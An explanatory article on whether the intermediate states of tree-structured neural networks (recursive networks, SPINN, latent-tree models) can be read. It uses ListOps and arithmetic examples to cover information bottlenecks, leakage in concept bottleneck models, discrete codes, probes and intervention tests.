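# Neural networks with hidden tree structure: can their intermediate states be read?

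## Trees, stacks and hidden structure in neural networks

A neural network turns lists of numbers, called vectors, into other vectors, and people can seldom tell what the intermediate vectors represent. Some networks organise this computation as a tree. They group neighbouring pieces of the input, compute a vector for each group, combine small groups into larger ones, and take the answer from the vector for the whole input. Researchers have built such networks for sentences, where words form phrases and phrases form longer phrases, and for formulas, where brackets mark the groups.

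The tree structure seems to make the network easier to interpret because each vector belongs to one definite piece of the input. In the purest designs, all information about that piece reaches later steps through that vector. So far, the evidence that people can read these vectors, and that the network uses the information they find there, is considerably stronger for arithmetic than for English.

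### A recursive network and a small expression

A recursive network applies one learned function again and again along a tree. The function takes the vectors of two children and returns a vector for their parent; researchers call it the composition function. The vector at a node, its node state, stands for everything below that node. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the basic rule:

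parent = σ(A·left + B·right + b)

Here "left" and "right" are the children's vectors, A and B are learned weight matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ maps every entry of the result into a fixed range. The network uses the same A, B and b at every node, so it can handle trees of any shape. A final layer turns the root's vector into an answer.

This simple rule trains badly on deep trees because the training signal shrinks as it travels down from the root. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026), which still builds sentence vectors with recursive networks, describes the usual remedy, the Tree-LSTM. This network gives each node a second vector that acts as a memory. A parent's memory is the sum of a share of each child's memory and some new material. Learned "gates" between 0 and 1 set the shares for each entry of the vector. Information can therefore pass up through many levels almost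 unchanged. Most of the early networks discussed below use this composition function or a close variant.

For watching such a network at work, English is an awkward choice. A sentence can have several defensible trees, and a network can often do well on a language task without any sensible tree at all. Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, therefore designed an artificial task in which the correct tree is known. Each input is a nested list of operations on single digits, and the answer is again a single digit. There are four operations:

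- MAX returns the largest item in its list.
- MIN returns the smallest.
- MED returns the median.
- SUM_MOD adds the items and keeps the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 8 give 5.

The running example is the expression [MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 7] 0]. The inner list evaluates to 4, so the outer list becomes 2, 3, 4, 0, and its maximum is 4.

A network reads this as nine tokens, since "[MAX" and each closing bracket count as one token each. The reference tree merges two items at a time, from left to right inside each list: "[MAX" joins with 2, the result joins with 3, and so on. Nangia and Bowman chose that direction because the operation comes first. Merging from the right would require holding all the digits in a list until reaching the operation.

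The running example is an easy one. Its tokens sit about four merges below the root on average, compared with 9.6 in the original dataset, which has 90,000 training and 10,000 test expressions. The task is still in use. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) trains on up to a million expressions and tests on longer, more deeply nested ones. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) has its models write out the value of every operation, starting with the inner ones, and counts an answer as correct only if the whole sequence is right. For the running example, the target sequence would be 4, then 4.

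### Building the same tree with a stack

A network can start without the whole tree. A shift-reduce parser builds a tree in one pass from left to right. It keeps unread tokens in a buffer and finished pieces of the tree on a stack, where only the top is accessible. Its two moves are SHIFT, which takes the next token from the buffer and puts it on top of the stack, and REDUCE, which takes the top two pieces off the stack, merges them, and puts the result back.

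*A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding* (Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a neural network called SPINN. Its stack holds vectors, and its REDUCE move applies the composition function to the top two. An input of N tokens takes N shifts and N − 1 reduces, so the running example takes 17 moves. The last column below shows what each new node state would need to hold if the network did the arithmetic in the obvious way.

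| Moves | What happens | New node covers | Its state needs to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | SHIFT [MAX, SHIFT 2, REDUCE | [MAX 2 | MAX, largest so far 2 |
| 4–5 | SHIFT 3, REDUCE | [MAX 2 3 | MAX, largest so far 3 |
| 6–8 | SHIFT [MIN, SHIFT 4, REDUCE | [MIN 4 | MIN, smallest so far 4 |
| 9–10 | SHIFT 7, REDUCE | [MIN 4 7 | MIN, smallest so far 4 |
| 11–12 | SHIFT ], REDUCE | [MIN 4 7] | the number 4 |
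| 13 | REDUCE | [MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 7] | MAX, largest so far 4 |
| 14–15 | SHIFT 0, REDUCE | [MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 7] 0 | MAX, largest so far 4 |
| 16–17 | SHIFT ], REDUCE | the whole expression | the number 4 |

From move 6 to move 12, the half-finished MAX list stays unchanged in the stack while the network processes the inner list on top of it. MED would need fuller states than these, because the running median is not enough to work out the next one, so the state has to keep track of the digits themselves.

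The plain form of SPINN computes the same function as a recursive network on the same tree. Bowman and colleagues used a stack so that the hardware could process many differently shaped trees at once, and they measured a speedup of up to 25 times. Their full model also has a component that reads along the sentence and feeds a running summary into every merge. This helps with ambiguous words, but it also means that a node's state can contain information from outside that node, which matters when trying to read the state.

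### When nobody supplies the tree

The 17 moves can come from three sources. A programmer can supply them with the input, or SPINN can predict them itself after training to imitate an existing parser's decisions. In the third case, which matters most here, the network never receives a correct tree and has to choose its own, called a latent tree.

In *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023) use "latent" for an object that captures some relevant property of the input, and that a model can infer from the input but normally does not observe. Unlike an ordinary hidden layer, they say, a latent object is designed to capture something in particular.

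In the running example, the training data contain only the nine tokens and the answer 4. Nine tokens allow 1,430 different binary trees, and the network has to find a good one from feedback on the answer alone.

The standard method of training makes this difficult. It calculates a gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. But the network must choose one tree or another, and nearly every small change to a weight leaves that choice the same. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the part of the network that scores possible merges learns nothing.

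### One choice between two merges

A single merge decision illustrates the problem and the three usual ways around it. Suppose a half-trained network is processing the fragment "[MIN 4 7" and each node state is a single number. The network can merge "[MIN" with 4 first, which is correct and gives the state 4, or it can merge 4 with 7 first. Suppose that when it merges two digits without an operation, it keeps the second, so the wrong merge gives 7. Suppose also that it currently scores the correct merge 1 and the wrong merge 2.

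A hard decision picks the option with the higher score, so the state is 7. Raising the correct merge's score from 1 to 1.01 leaves the state at 7.

**Soft blending.** A soft decision computes both merges and mixes the results. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, here e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27 for the correct merge and 0.73 for the wrong one. The state becomes 0.27 × 4 + 0.73 × 7, or about 6.2. The same nudge of 0.01 now lowers the state by about 0.006, towards the right value, so training has a gradient to follow. The drawback is that neither merge produces 6.2. Choi, Yoo and Lee (2017), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, object more generally that soft trees are ambiguous and so hard to interpret.

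Dividing the scores by a "temperature" below 1 sharpens the weights. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are practically 0 and 1 and the state is practically 7, so it is clean again, though wrong. But the effect of a nudge is more than 400 times weaker than before. Maillard, Clark and Yogatama (2017), in *Jointly Learning Sentence Embeddings and Syntax with Unsupervised Tree-LSTMs*, try to get both a clean state and a stronger effect from nudges by starting at a temperature of 1 and lowering it during training. Their network blends every way of splitting every stretch of the input. For nine tokens it needs 120 merges, while a single tree needs 8. Nangia and Bowman left the model out of their ListOps tests because of how much computation it needs.

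**Straight-through with Gumbel noise.** The straight-through estimator uses the hard choice in the forward pass and the gradient of the soft choice in the backward pass. In the example, the network computes with 7, but training updates the scores as if the weights had been 0.27 and 0.73. Niculae and colleagues say that this gradient is, strictly speaking, incorrect but often works.

Used alone, it would make the network repeat the same wrong merge until the correct one scored higher. Choi and colleagues therefore add random noise to each score before picking the higher one. The noise, called Gumbel noise, is g = −log(−log u), where u is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each score. Each merge then wins with exactly its softmax probability, so the network tries the correct merge 27% of the time. For example, if u is 0.9 for the correct merge and 0.5 for the wrong one, the noise terms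 are 2.25 and 0.37, the totals are 3.25 and 2.37, and the network picks the correct merge.

Their full network, the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, scores all adjacent pairs of nodes, merges one pair, copies the other nodes to the next layer, and repeats until a single node remains. In the running example, it has eight candidate pairs in the first round, seven in the second, and so on. After training, it drops the noise and merges the highest-scoring pair in each round.

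**Reinforcement learning.** *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning* (Yogatama, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) treats SHIFT and REDUCE as moves in a game. A small network gives each move a probability, and the program samples a sequence of moves. The reward at the end depends on how much probability the model then gives to the correct answer. Moves that led to a high reward become more likely.

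Suppose the reward in the two-merge example is 1 for the correct merge and 0 for the wrong one. The standard update then raises the correct merge's score by 0.73 on the 27% of tries that succeed and leaves it unchanged on the others. The average, 0.20, is the true gradient of the expected reward. But individual updates are noisy, and in the running example all 17 moves share one reward, so training is slow.

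Niculae and colleagues also point out that a policy which picks evenly between the game's allowed moves favours lopsided trees. This starting bias may partly explain why such a network produces a lopsided tree.

In their review, Niculae and colleagues cite a comparison of soft and straight-through methods from *Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* (Mihaylova, Niculae and Martins, 2020), which included a task with a hidden choice that the experimenters had built in. Soft methods trained faster and depended less on initialization, and both kinds reached similar accuracy on the final task. But straight-through methods were better at recovering the hidden choice, which matters for reading the result. So accuracy on the task is a poor guide to whether the network found the intended structure.

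### Scoring a tree

Researchers compare a network's tree with a reference tree by listing the groups of tokens in each and counting the groups that occur in both. Precision is the share of the network's groups that also occur in the reference tree. Recall is the share of the reference tree's groups that also occur in the network's tree. Parse F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), usually multiplied by 100.

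A network that ignores the inner brackets and merges the running example strictly from left to right still gets a fairly high score. Single tokens and the whole expression are correct in any tree, so they are not counted, which leaves seven groups in each tree. The network's tree shares four of these with the correct tree: "[MAX 2", "[MAX 2 3", "[MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 7]", and that last group with the 0 added. Precision and recall are both 4/7, so the F1 is 57, even though the network missed every group inside the inner list. A right-branching tree, which always splits off the first item, shares none of the seven groups and scores 0.

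Nangia and Bowman report that, over the full dataset, purely left-branching trees get an F1 of 41.6 and right-branching ones get 8.8. An F1 score means little without these trivial baselines for comparison.

The score also depends on which groups are counted. Counting the whole expression as a group raises the score of the left-to-right tree above from 57 to 62.5. *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (2019) notes that the original scoring standard counted such groups and that some later work left them out.

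Reference trees for English often join three or more parts at once, but most of these networks can join only two, so they have to propose extra groups. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) works through a sentence in which a model proposes six groups, the reference has four, and two match, so precision is 33%, recall is 50%, and F1 is about 40. On many sentences, even the best possible binary tree would score below 100, which is why *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (2020) reports the highest score any binary tree could reach next to its results.

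None of this measures whether anyone can read the node states. The left-to-right network with its F1 of 57 could still answer 4 if its vector for "[MAX 2 3 [MIN 4" had room for two unfinished lists at once. Nangia and Bowman show a real case in which a network built the wrong tree, merging three SUM_MOD operations in a strange order, and still got the correct answer of 7. Conversely, a network with an F1 of 100 could spread its 4 for the inner list over a hundred numbers in a code that no person recognises. The tree shows which tokens a state covers, but not what the state holds or whether the network uses it.

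In the running example, the inner list and the whole expression both evaluate to 4, so finding a 4 at the root does not show that the network took it from the inner list. A better test is to overwrite the inner list's state with the one the network uses for a 1 and check whether the answer drops to 3.

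## Why a tree might force information through readable states

Node states are worth reading because, in a recursive network with a fixed tree, the tokens below a node can affect the answer only through that node's state. If the network correctly evaluates [MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 7] 0], which equals 4, and similar expressions, the state for [MIN 4 7] has to hold a 4 in some form.

People who hope to read such networks also assume that the state holds little besides the 4, that a person can recognise the 4 in it, and that later merges use it as a 4. The wiring doesn't guarantee any of this. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the network is built and trained, so researchers have to check them case by case.

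### The bottleneck as a formula

Write X for the tokens below a node, h for the node's state, R for the rest of the input and Y for the network's output. Mutual information, I(A;B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Then:

I(X;Y | R) ≤ I(X;h)

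Someone who already knows the rest of the input can learn no more about the tokens below the node from the output than from the node's state.

Two facts are enough to prove this. The network computes Y from h and R alone, and no computation can add information about X that its inputs lacked. The network also computes h from X alone, so knowing R cannot make h more informative about X. Neither fact holds for the full version of SPINN, because of its running summary.

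Suppose the inner list of the running example is equally likely to evaluate to any digit. The outer list is then the maximum of 2, 3, 0 and that digit. Inner values from 0 to 3 all give the answer 3, so the answer gives only about 2.5 bits of information about the inner list. If the outer operation were SUM_MOD, every inner value would give a different answer, which would provide 3.3 bits. The network computes the inner state before merging it with anything outside the inner list, so the state must encode the whole digit to work for both operations.

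Node states are hard to read mostly because the inequality sets a minimum for what a state holds but no maximum. A state that contained only the digit 4 would satisfy it, and so would one that also contained the operation MIN and the discarded 7.

### How many bits a node needs

A closed list has to pass on only one digit. Distinguishing the ten possible digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whether the list contains two digits or fifty nested lists.

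A half-read list needs a larger state, which has to include the operation (one of four, so 2 bits) and a summary of the digits so far. The summary is the largest digit for MAX, but for MED it may have to include every digit, with repeats, though not their order.

| Digits read so far | Possible summaries for MAX | Possible summaries for MED |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (3.3 bits) | 10 (3.3 bits) |
| 2 | 10 (3.3 bits) | 55 (5.8 bits) |
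| 3 | 10 (3.3 bits) | 220 (7.8 bits) |
| 4 | 10 (3.3 bits) | 715 (9.5 bits) |

The network has to distinguish all 715 collections only if lists can have seven items. Three more zeros would then make the smallest of the first four digits the median, so the network must keep that digit. If no list has more than five items, only the two middle digits can still affect the result, which leaves 55 possibilities. The amount of information a state must hold therefore depends on the data as well as on the operation.

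As a network passes over a list, MAX, MIN and SUM_MOD need only a constant amount of memory, but MED needs an amount that grows with the list. Nangia and Bowman write that the amount is constant for all their operations, which is wrong for MED, but they are right that a network reading from left to right into a single vector has to keep track of every unfinished list at once. Ten nested MAX lists would therefore take about 53 bits. In a recursive network, no node has to hold more than one unfinished list. SPINN's stack stores the same total, but in separate vectors, which a person can examine one at a time.

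### Ways around the bottleneck

These requirements are tiny compared with the size of the states. A vector of 128 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, has 4,096 bits. A network cannot use all of them reliably, but even if only the sign of each number mattered, the state would hold 128 bits, and the job needs only 3.3. ListOps has 15 different tokens, so each fits in 4 bits, and 128 bits could encode a list of 32 tokens. The network could then copy the list up the tree and do the arithmetic later.

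The excess is also hard to measure. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, points out that information is hard to define usefully in an ordinary network because each input produces one exact vector. If ten thousand lists produce ten thousand slightly different vectors, each vector formally identifies its list, however small the differences are.

The usual remedy is to add noise. The network produces an average and a spread for each entry, then draws the entry's value at random from a distribution with that average and spread, so later steps cannot rely on differences much smaller than the spread. Training also penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how much this distribution differs from a fixed standard one. Averaged over inputs, the KL divergence is an upper bound on the information that gets through.

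Murphy applied such a penalty to all 36 components that move information between patches of an image in a small image classifier. With no communication between patches, the classifier was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified one. Allowing roughly 1.4 bits for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and allowing 1.4 bits per patch raised it by about two more. So a little communication can help, though here it did not recover the full accuracy. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to the nodes of a tree.

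The bound can be loose. Suppose an entry's mean is either −3 or +3, with equal probability, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The entry carries just under 1 bit, but its KL divergence from the standard distribution is about 6.5 bits. A high divergence therefore doesn't show that an entry carries much information, although a low one does guarantee that it carries little.

Soft merging also lets information bypass the node. In the running example, the soft network of Maillard and colleagues computes states for 36 stretches of two or more tokens, and 15 of them combine part of the inner list with tokens outside it, such as "3 [MIN 4" and "7] 0". The states for these 15 stretches pass information up without going through the state for [MIN 4 7]. Sharp weights make their contributions small, but a later layer can multiply them by a large number, so the information may survive.

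Hard decisions close these routes, but the choice of tree can also carry information. In the general scheme described by Niculae and colleagues, the later part of the network receives both the chosen structure and the original input. Nine tokens allow 1,430 trees, so the choice can carry up to 10.5 bits, about three times as much as a digit. In an extreme case, the part that scores merges could compute the answer from the digits and encode it as one of ten tree shapes. The composition function would then only need to recognise the shape, and a person looking for values in the node states would find none.

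That extreme is far-fetched, but milder versions are easier to imagine. If a network always merged the largest digit first, its tree would reveal which digit was largest before the network computed anything. The reference trees in ListOps avoid this problem because they depend on where the operations and brackets are, not on which digits are in the lists.

A state can be hard to read even if it has only enough capacity for the information it must carry. Suppose a node could pass on only one of ten symbols, each standing for a digit. The digits can be assigned to the symbols in about 3.6 million ways, and nothing in training favors the one where symbol 4 means four. A person can work out the assignment from examples, but this is much harder when 715 collections of digits are spread over 128 numbers.

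### Leakage when the intended reading is known

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in a simpler kind of network, the concept bottleneck model, which usually classifies images. It first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and then predicts a label, such as the species of bird, from those concepts alone. Each concept acts as a node state, with the advantage that the training data include its intended meaning.

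A hard concept bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept. A soft one passes on a number, usually the predicted probability. Leakage is information that bypasses the concepts, or that their values carry in addition to what the concept names describe.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. Neither concept was true of any image, so the concepts should have been useless and the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

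The first network finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training did not reward leaking. It leaked because a probability also reflects how closely an image resembles a 4, which differs from one digit to another. A soft node state in a tree could leak in the same way, even if the final task played no part in its training.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images and recording which side each image fell on. With 100 such concepts, the second network reached 92% accuracy from soft values and 78% from hard ones. Hard values leaked less, but 100 yes-or-no answers can still carry up to 100 bits about an image, whatever the concepts are called.

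Leakage gets worse when training rewards it. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with two concepts, "fur" and "tail", which apply equally to cats and dogs. The first stage can give "fur" a slightly higher probability for cats and "tail" a slightly higher one for dogs. The second stage can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities, although the concepts themselves don't distinguish cats from dogs.

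In their tests on photographs of 200 bird species, they trained one soft model with most of the weight on the final label. It named the species correctly for 82% of the images but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1%. That is a strict standard, but their best hard model met it for 81% of the images, with almost the same accuracy on species.

They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should help. The hard models improved, but the soft models trained partly to predict the label got worse, because the corrections removed information hidden in the probabilities. A person who read "fur: 0.9" in such a model as only the probability of fur would have misunderstood it.

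Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the lack of a limit on what a state can hold. Training a state to predict a concept makes it hold information about that concept, but does not stop it from holding other information, up to the entire input. They call such a state sufficient but not minimal.

The researchers tested this on images of simple three-dimensional scenes, where the task was to name an object's shape. Orientation was irrelevant to the task and not among the concepts, but the states of an ordinary concept bottleneck still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation. When they added a penalty for anything in a state that its concept could not predict, this figure fell to zero.

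At the gentlest setting of the penalty, the states had also lost nearly all trace of the wall and floor colours. But the network still classified the shape correctly every time, whereas at the strictest setting its accuracy fell to 30%. Information about the shape must therefore still have been getting through at the gentlest setting. A low leakage measurement doesn't rule out leakage of information that wasn't measured.

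Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects to that drop to 30%. If the named concepts omit something the task needs, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. With only 22 concepts for the birds, such a model was right 48% of the time, while a model with 500 additional, unnamed numbers was right 73% of the time and predicted the named concepts about equally well.

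Correcting the named concepts still improved the leaky model's answers, but only because its training had penalised wrong labels when the model was given all the true concepts. Without that penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it "benign leakage" when the extra information covers what the concepts omit and the part that represents each concept can be changed separately.

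This is a good defence of leakage if the goal is accurate answers and working corrections, but a weaker one if the goal is to read the network, since much of the accuracy comes from 500 unnamed numbers. Adding unnamed slots also doesn't reliably keep information about other concepts out of the named ones. When Mahinpei and colleagues left one of three concepts unnamed and gave the network a spare slot for it, the network did not consistently represent the concept there, and traces of it remained in the two named slots.

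How far the defence applies to trees depends on the task. In ListOps, a closed list needs to pass on only its digit, so the intended reading is complete and leakage is unnecessary. With English phrases, nobody has a complete account of what each one contributes to its sentence. Limiting a phrase's state to what people can name might therefore make the model worse at the task, as in the bird experiment.

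Hard concepts are still the most dependable protection, but they often make a model less accurate. Park (2026) points out in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that a yes-or-no value discards information that a probability would keep.

Park's own model avoids this loss. It keeps its concepts binary but also learns which ones tend to occur together, so correcting one updates the others. It identified 72% of the birds, compared with 68% for a soft concept bottleneck, and Park reports that it does not leak.

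### Codes that people can count

In a tree, the equivalent of a hard concept is a discrete code. The network keeps a short list of stored vectors, the codebook, and replaces each state with the nearest one. Later steps receive only that vector's number in the list. Picking the nearest vector is a hard decision, so training has the same zero-gradient problem as with trees. The straight-through estimator is a common workaround.

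In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) argues that such codes serve as a record. The sequence of symbols is everything that passed through, so people can count the symbols, compare them between inputs and test statistically what they are associated with. With eight codes, each symbol carries at most 3 bits. But Liu notes that a symbol such as "5" has no meaning of its own, so people have to establish one from the inputs that produce it.

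Liu attached eight codes to an already trained video network and compared clips of different actions. The codes depended on the action but carried only 0.04 to 0.12 bits of information about it, out of a possible 3. The network also kept computing with its full vectors, so a person reading only the codes would miss some of what it used. In a tree, the codes would be a complete record only if they replaced the node states in the computation.

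Eight codes would be too few for ListOps because each of the ten digits needs its own code. Sixteen would be enough for closed lists, with only 0.7 bits to spare, and a person could work out what each code means by listing the values that go with it. But half-read lists pass through the same kind of node, and they need a codebook large enough for 715 collections of digits. With, say, 1,024 codes, or 10 bits, every closed list would have 6.7 unused bits, which again leaves room for leakage, though far less than in a vector of 128 numbers.

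### Three tests

Researchers can put three questions to any network of this kind, and the answers can differ.

If the network makes hard decisions, people can read the tree by writing down its merges, then compare it with a reference tree using parse F1 and the trivial baselines. If it makes soft decisions, they first have to check that the weights are close to 0 or 1, because otherwise there is no single tree to compare. In the running example, the tree should contain a node that covers exactly [MIN 4 7].

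If a node's state is a discrete code, a table matching codes to values may be enough for people to read the node's value. If the state is a vector, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a quantity from an internal state. For [MIN 4 7], the probe should predict 4 from the node's state, and it should be equally accurate on lists that were not in its training data.

If the state only stored the list's tokens, a powerful probe could learn to compute the minimum itself, so its success would not show that the network had computed it. Keeping the probe simple helps, as does training a second probe to look for the discarded 7. The 7 is no longer needed once the list is closed, so finding it in the state is a sign of leakage.

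Researchers can test whether the answer depends on a node's state by replacing the state of [MIN 4 7] with that of [MIN 8 9] and leaving everything else alone. The answer should change from 4 to 8. The original expression contains no 8, so the network is unlikely to produce one by accident. If the answer stays at 4, information about the inner list is reaching the output by another route. In a Tree-LSTM, researchers must replace the node's memory vector together with its state, because the network passes both up the tree.

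In a strictly recursive network with a fixed tree, the rest of the network computes the same thing after this swap as in an ordinary run on [MAX 2 3 [MIN 8 9] 0], so the swap succeeds whenever the network can solve that expression. Success confirms that the subexpression affects the answer only through its state, but not that the digit is the part of the state that matters.

A stricter test is to replace the state of [MIN 4 7] with the state of [MAX 4 1], which also stands for a 4. The answer should still be 4. If it changes, the network is using something in the state besides the digit.

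Researchers can also build a state from the reading alone, for example by averaging the states of many different lists that evaluate to 8. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each list. If the network still answers 8, the shared part is enough to produce the right answer. If it fails, the reading may leave out something the network uses, or the average may be unlike any state that occurred in training. Researchers would need further swaps to tell which.

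## Networks given the correct tree: arithmetic and film reviews

The clearest case of readable node states comes from arithmetic. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small networks on expressions such as (10 − (5 + 3)), which combine whole numbers between −10 and 10 using plus, minus and brackets. Brackets surround every operation, so each expression has exactly one tree, which the recursive networks received as part of the input.

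Each merge takes three children: a number or finished sub-expression, an operator, and another number or sub-expression. Otherwise the composition function is the basic one, with tanh keeping every entry between −1 and 1. Each word and each node has a vector of only two numbers, so the whole composition function has 14 learned numbers, and a node state can be plotted as a point on a page.

The researchers ran the network on two expressions at a time, and a classifier on top predicted whether the first was smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. The training data never included the value of an expression. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test expressions up to nine. Six of the eight networks reached a test accuracy of 0.98 to 0.99, while the other two stayed at chance. Training can therefore fail even with the correct tree, but the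 six successful networks also worked on expressions longer than those in training.

### How the two-number network adds and subtracts

Hupkes and colleagues split each merge into three steps. The network multiplies each child's vector by a separate block of weights (project), adds up the results and the offset (sum), and applies tanh (squash).

The vectors for the 21 numbers looked disorganised when plotted, but projection put them in order. Left children fall along one line and right children along another, almost at right angles to it. The projections of plus and minus point in roughly opposite directions. When the projections are summed, one coordinate becomes so large that tanh flattens it to almost exactly 1, and the operator determines which coordinate this is. Sub-expressions that end in an addition therefore lie on the line x = 1, and those that end in a subtraction lie on the line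 y = 1. The value of a sub-expression can be encoded only by its position along the line.

A set of round weights, chosen here to reproduce this geometry, makes the trick easier to follow. Suppose x + y = 1 + v/100 for any state that stands for the value v, so that 8 can be (1, 0.08) or (0.08, 1). Write t for x + y. A left child contributes (t, t) and a right child (−t, t). Plus contributes (2, −2), minus contributes (−2, 2), and the offset is (2, 0). The network then evaluates (10 − (5 + 3)) in two merges:

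| | 5 + 3 | 10 − (the result) |
|---|---|---|
| Left child | (1.05, 1.05) | (1.10, 1.10) |
| Operator | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| Right child | (−1.03, 1.03) | (−1.08, 1.08) |
| Offset | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Sum | (4.02, 0.08) | (0.02, 4.18) |
| After tanh | (1.00, 0.08) | (0.02, 1.00) |

The states correctly represent 8 and 2. Because the two lines are at right angles, every merge calculates both the difference of its children (in x) and their sum (in y). The operator then shifts the unwanted result up into the range where tanh is nearly flat.

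Besides the value, these states hold a little information about which operation came last. An 8 from 5 + 3 is (1, 0.08), and an 8 from 10 − 2 is (0.08, 1). This is leakage by the definition above, but it is harmless because the next merge uses only x + y. The trained network behaves similarly. Hupkes and colleagues found that the next projection puts both kinds of state onto the same lines, so swapping one 8 for the other should leave the answer nearly unchanged.

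The squashing step slightly distorts values. With these weights, tanh turns 0.50 into 0.46, so a 50 comes out as a 46. These errors build up with every merge, which may be why the trained network did worse on deeper trees, whether they branched left or right.

This is better evidence than a probe could give, because it shows how the composition function uses the value as well as where the value is.

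### What larger states allow

Hupkes and colleagues' claim that the architecture forces the network to work recursively is true of the order of the merges, but a network with larger states could postpone the arithmetic, as described earlier.

Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, tested this with Tree-LSTMs whose states had 150 numbers. They added an exception to the same kind of arithmetic. A 0 in the right half of the tree stands for the first number in the whole expression, so (4 + (0 + 3)) equals 4 + 4 + 3, or 11. The node (0 + 3) has no single correct value, because its value depends on the 4, which lies outside it. The node has to pass something like "3, plus one number to fill in later" up the tree.

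Only 12% of the training expressions contained the exception. Early in training, the networks treated every 0 as an ordinary zero, but by the end they came close to the right answers on the exceptions too. A recursive network with enough capacity can therefore carry tokens up the tree and do part of the computation later.

Dankers and Titov then restricted the states in three ways: adding a KL penalty, randomly switching off entries during training, and using smaller vectors. All three hurt the exceptions far more than the regular expressions. When the restriction was strong enough, the networks kept treating 0 as zero.

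In this experiment, the network had to carry tokens up the tree to answer correctly. The result means that the tree alone shouldn't be expected to produce the clean geometry of the two-number network. It doesn't show that a large network would carry tokens upward on ordinary arithmetic, where passing up the value is enough.

### Networks that read from left to right

Hupkes and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single state for everything read so far. These networks received brackets as extra tokens instead of the tree, so an expression with nine numbers was 33 tokens long for them and 17 for the recursive network. Each state consisted of 15 numbers, and a final layer predicted the value of the expression as a weighted sum of them.

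Three of the 20 simple recurrent networks learned nothing about the structure, and it was unclear how much the rest had learned. The other 20 networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which use learned gates to control how much of each entry to keep at each step. Most of the GRUs did well, and their error grew only slowly with length.

A GRU has no tree built into its wiring, so researchers have to work out what it calculates at each point as well as how. Hupkes and colleagues considered two possible strategies. The recursive strategy evaluates the innermost brackets first, keeping unfinished results on a stack. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, so it has to remember whether the minus signs outside the current brackets reverse the next operation.

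On (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies need different numbers in memory:

| Read so far | Recursive: value in current brackets | Recursive: set aside | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 | 5 | nothing | 5 |
| (5 − ((2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) | −1 | nothing | −1 |

The researchers first looked at individual entries of the state. Two of the 15 changed sharply whenever the cumulative strategy would switch between adding and subtracting. But one of them had almost no weight in the final layer, so it is unclear whether the network used it.

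They then trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict from each state the number that a given strategy would hold at that point. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals of the cumulative strategy and at only 0.52 with the results of the recursive one. Another probe predicted whether the cumulative strategy was adding or subtracting. It was right at least 98% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% on those with nine.

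The evidence clearly favours the cumulative strategy, though Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU only roughly approximates it. The probe for the running total worked very well on left-branching expressions, such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), and badly on right-branching ones. On left-branching expressions, the two strategies hold the same number at every step, so the probe's success there doesn't show which one the GRU uses. The GRU also had much more trouble with right-branching expressions, although these should be easy to solve with the cumulative strategy, since it never has to return to an earlier sign in them. The predicted totals also changed gradually where the true ones jump.

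### Did the probe do the work?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from its own learning rather than from the states it reads. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, a language model. As a control, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict that. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed on the control only by memorising which word has which tag. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity.

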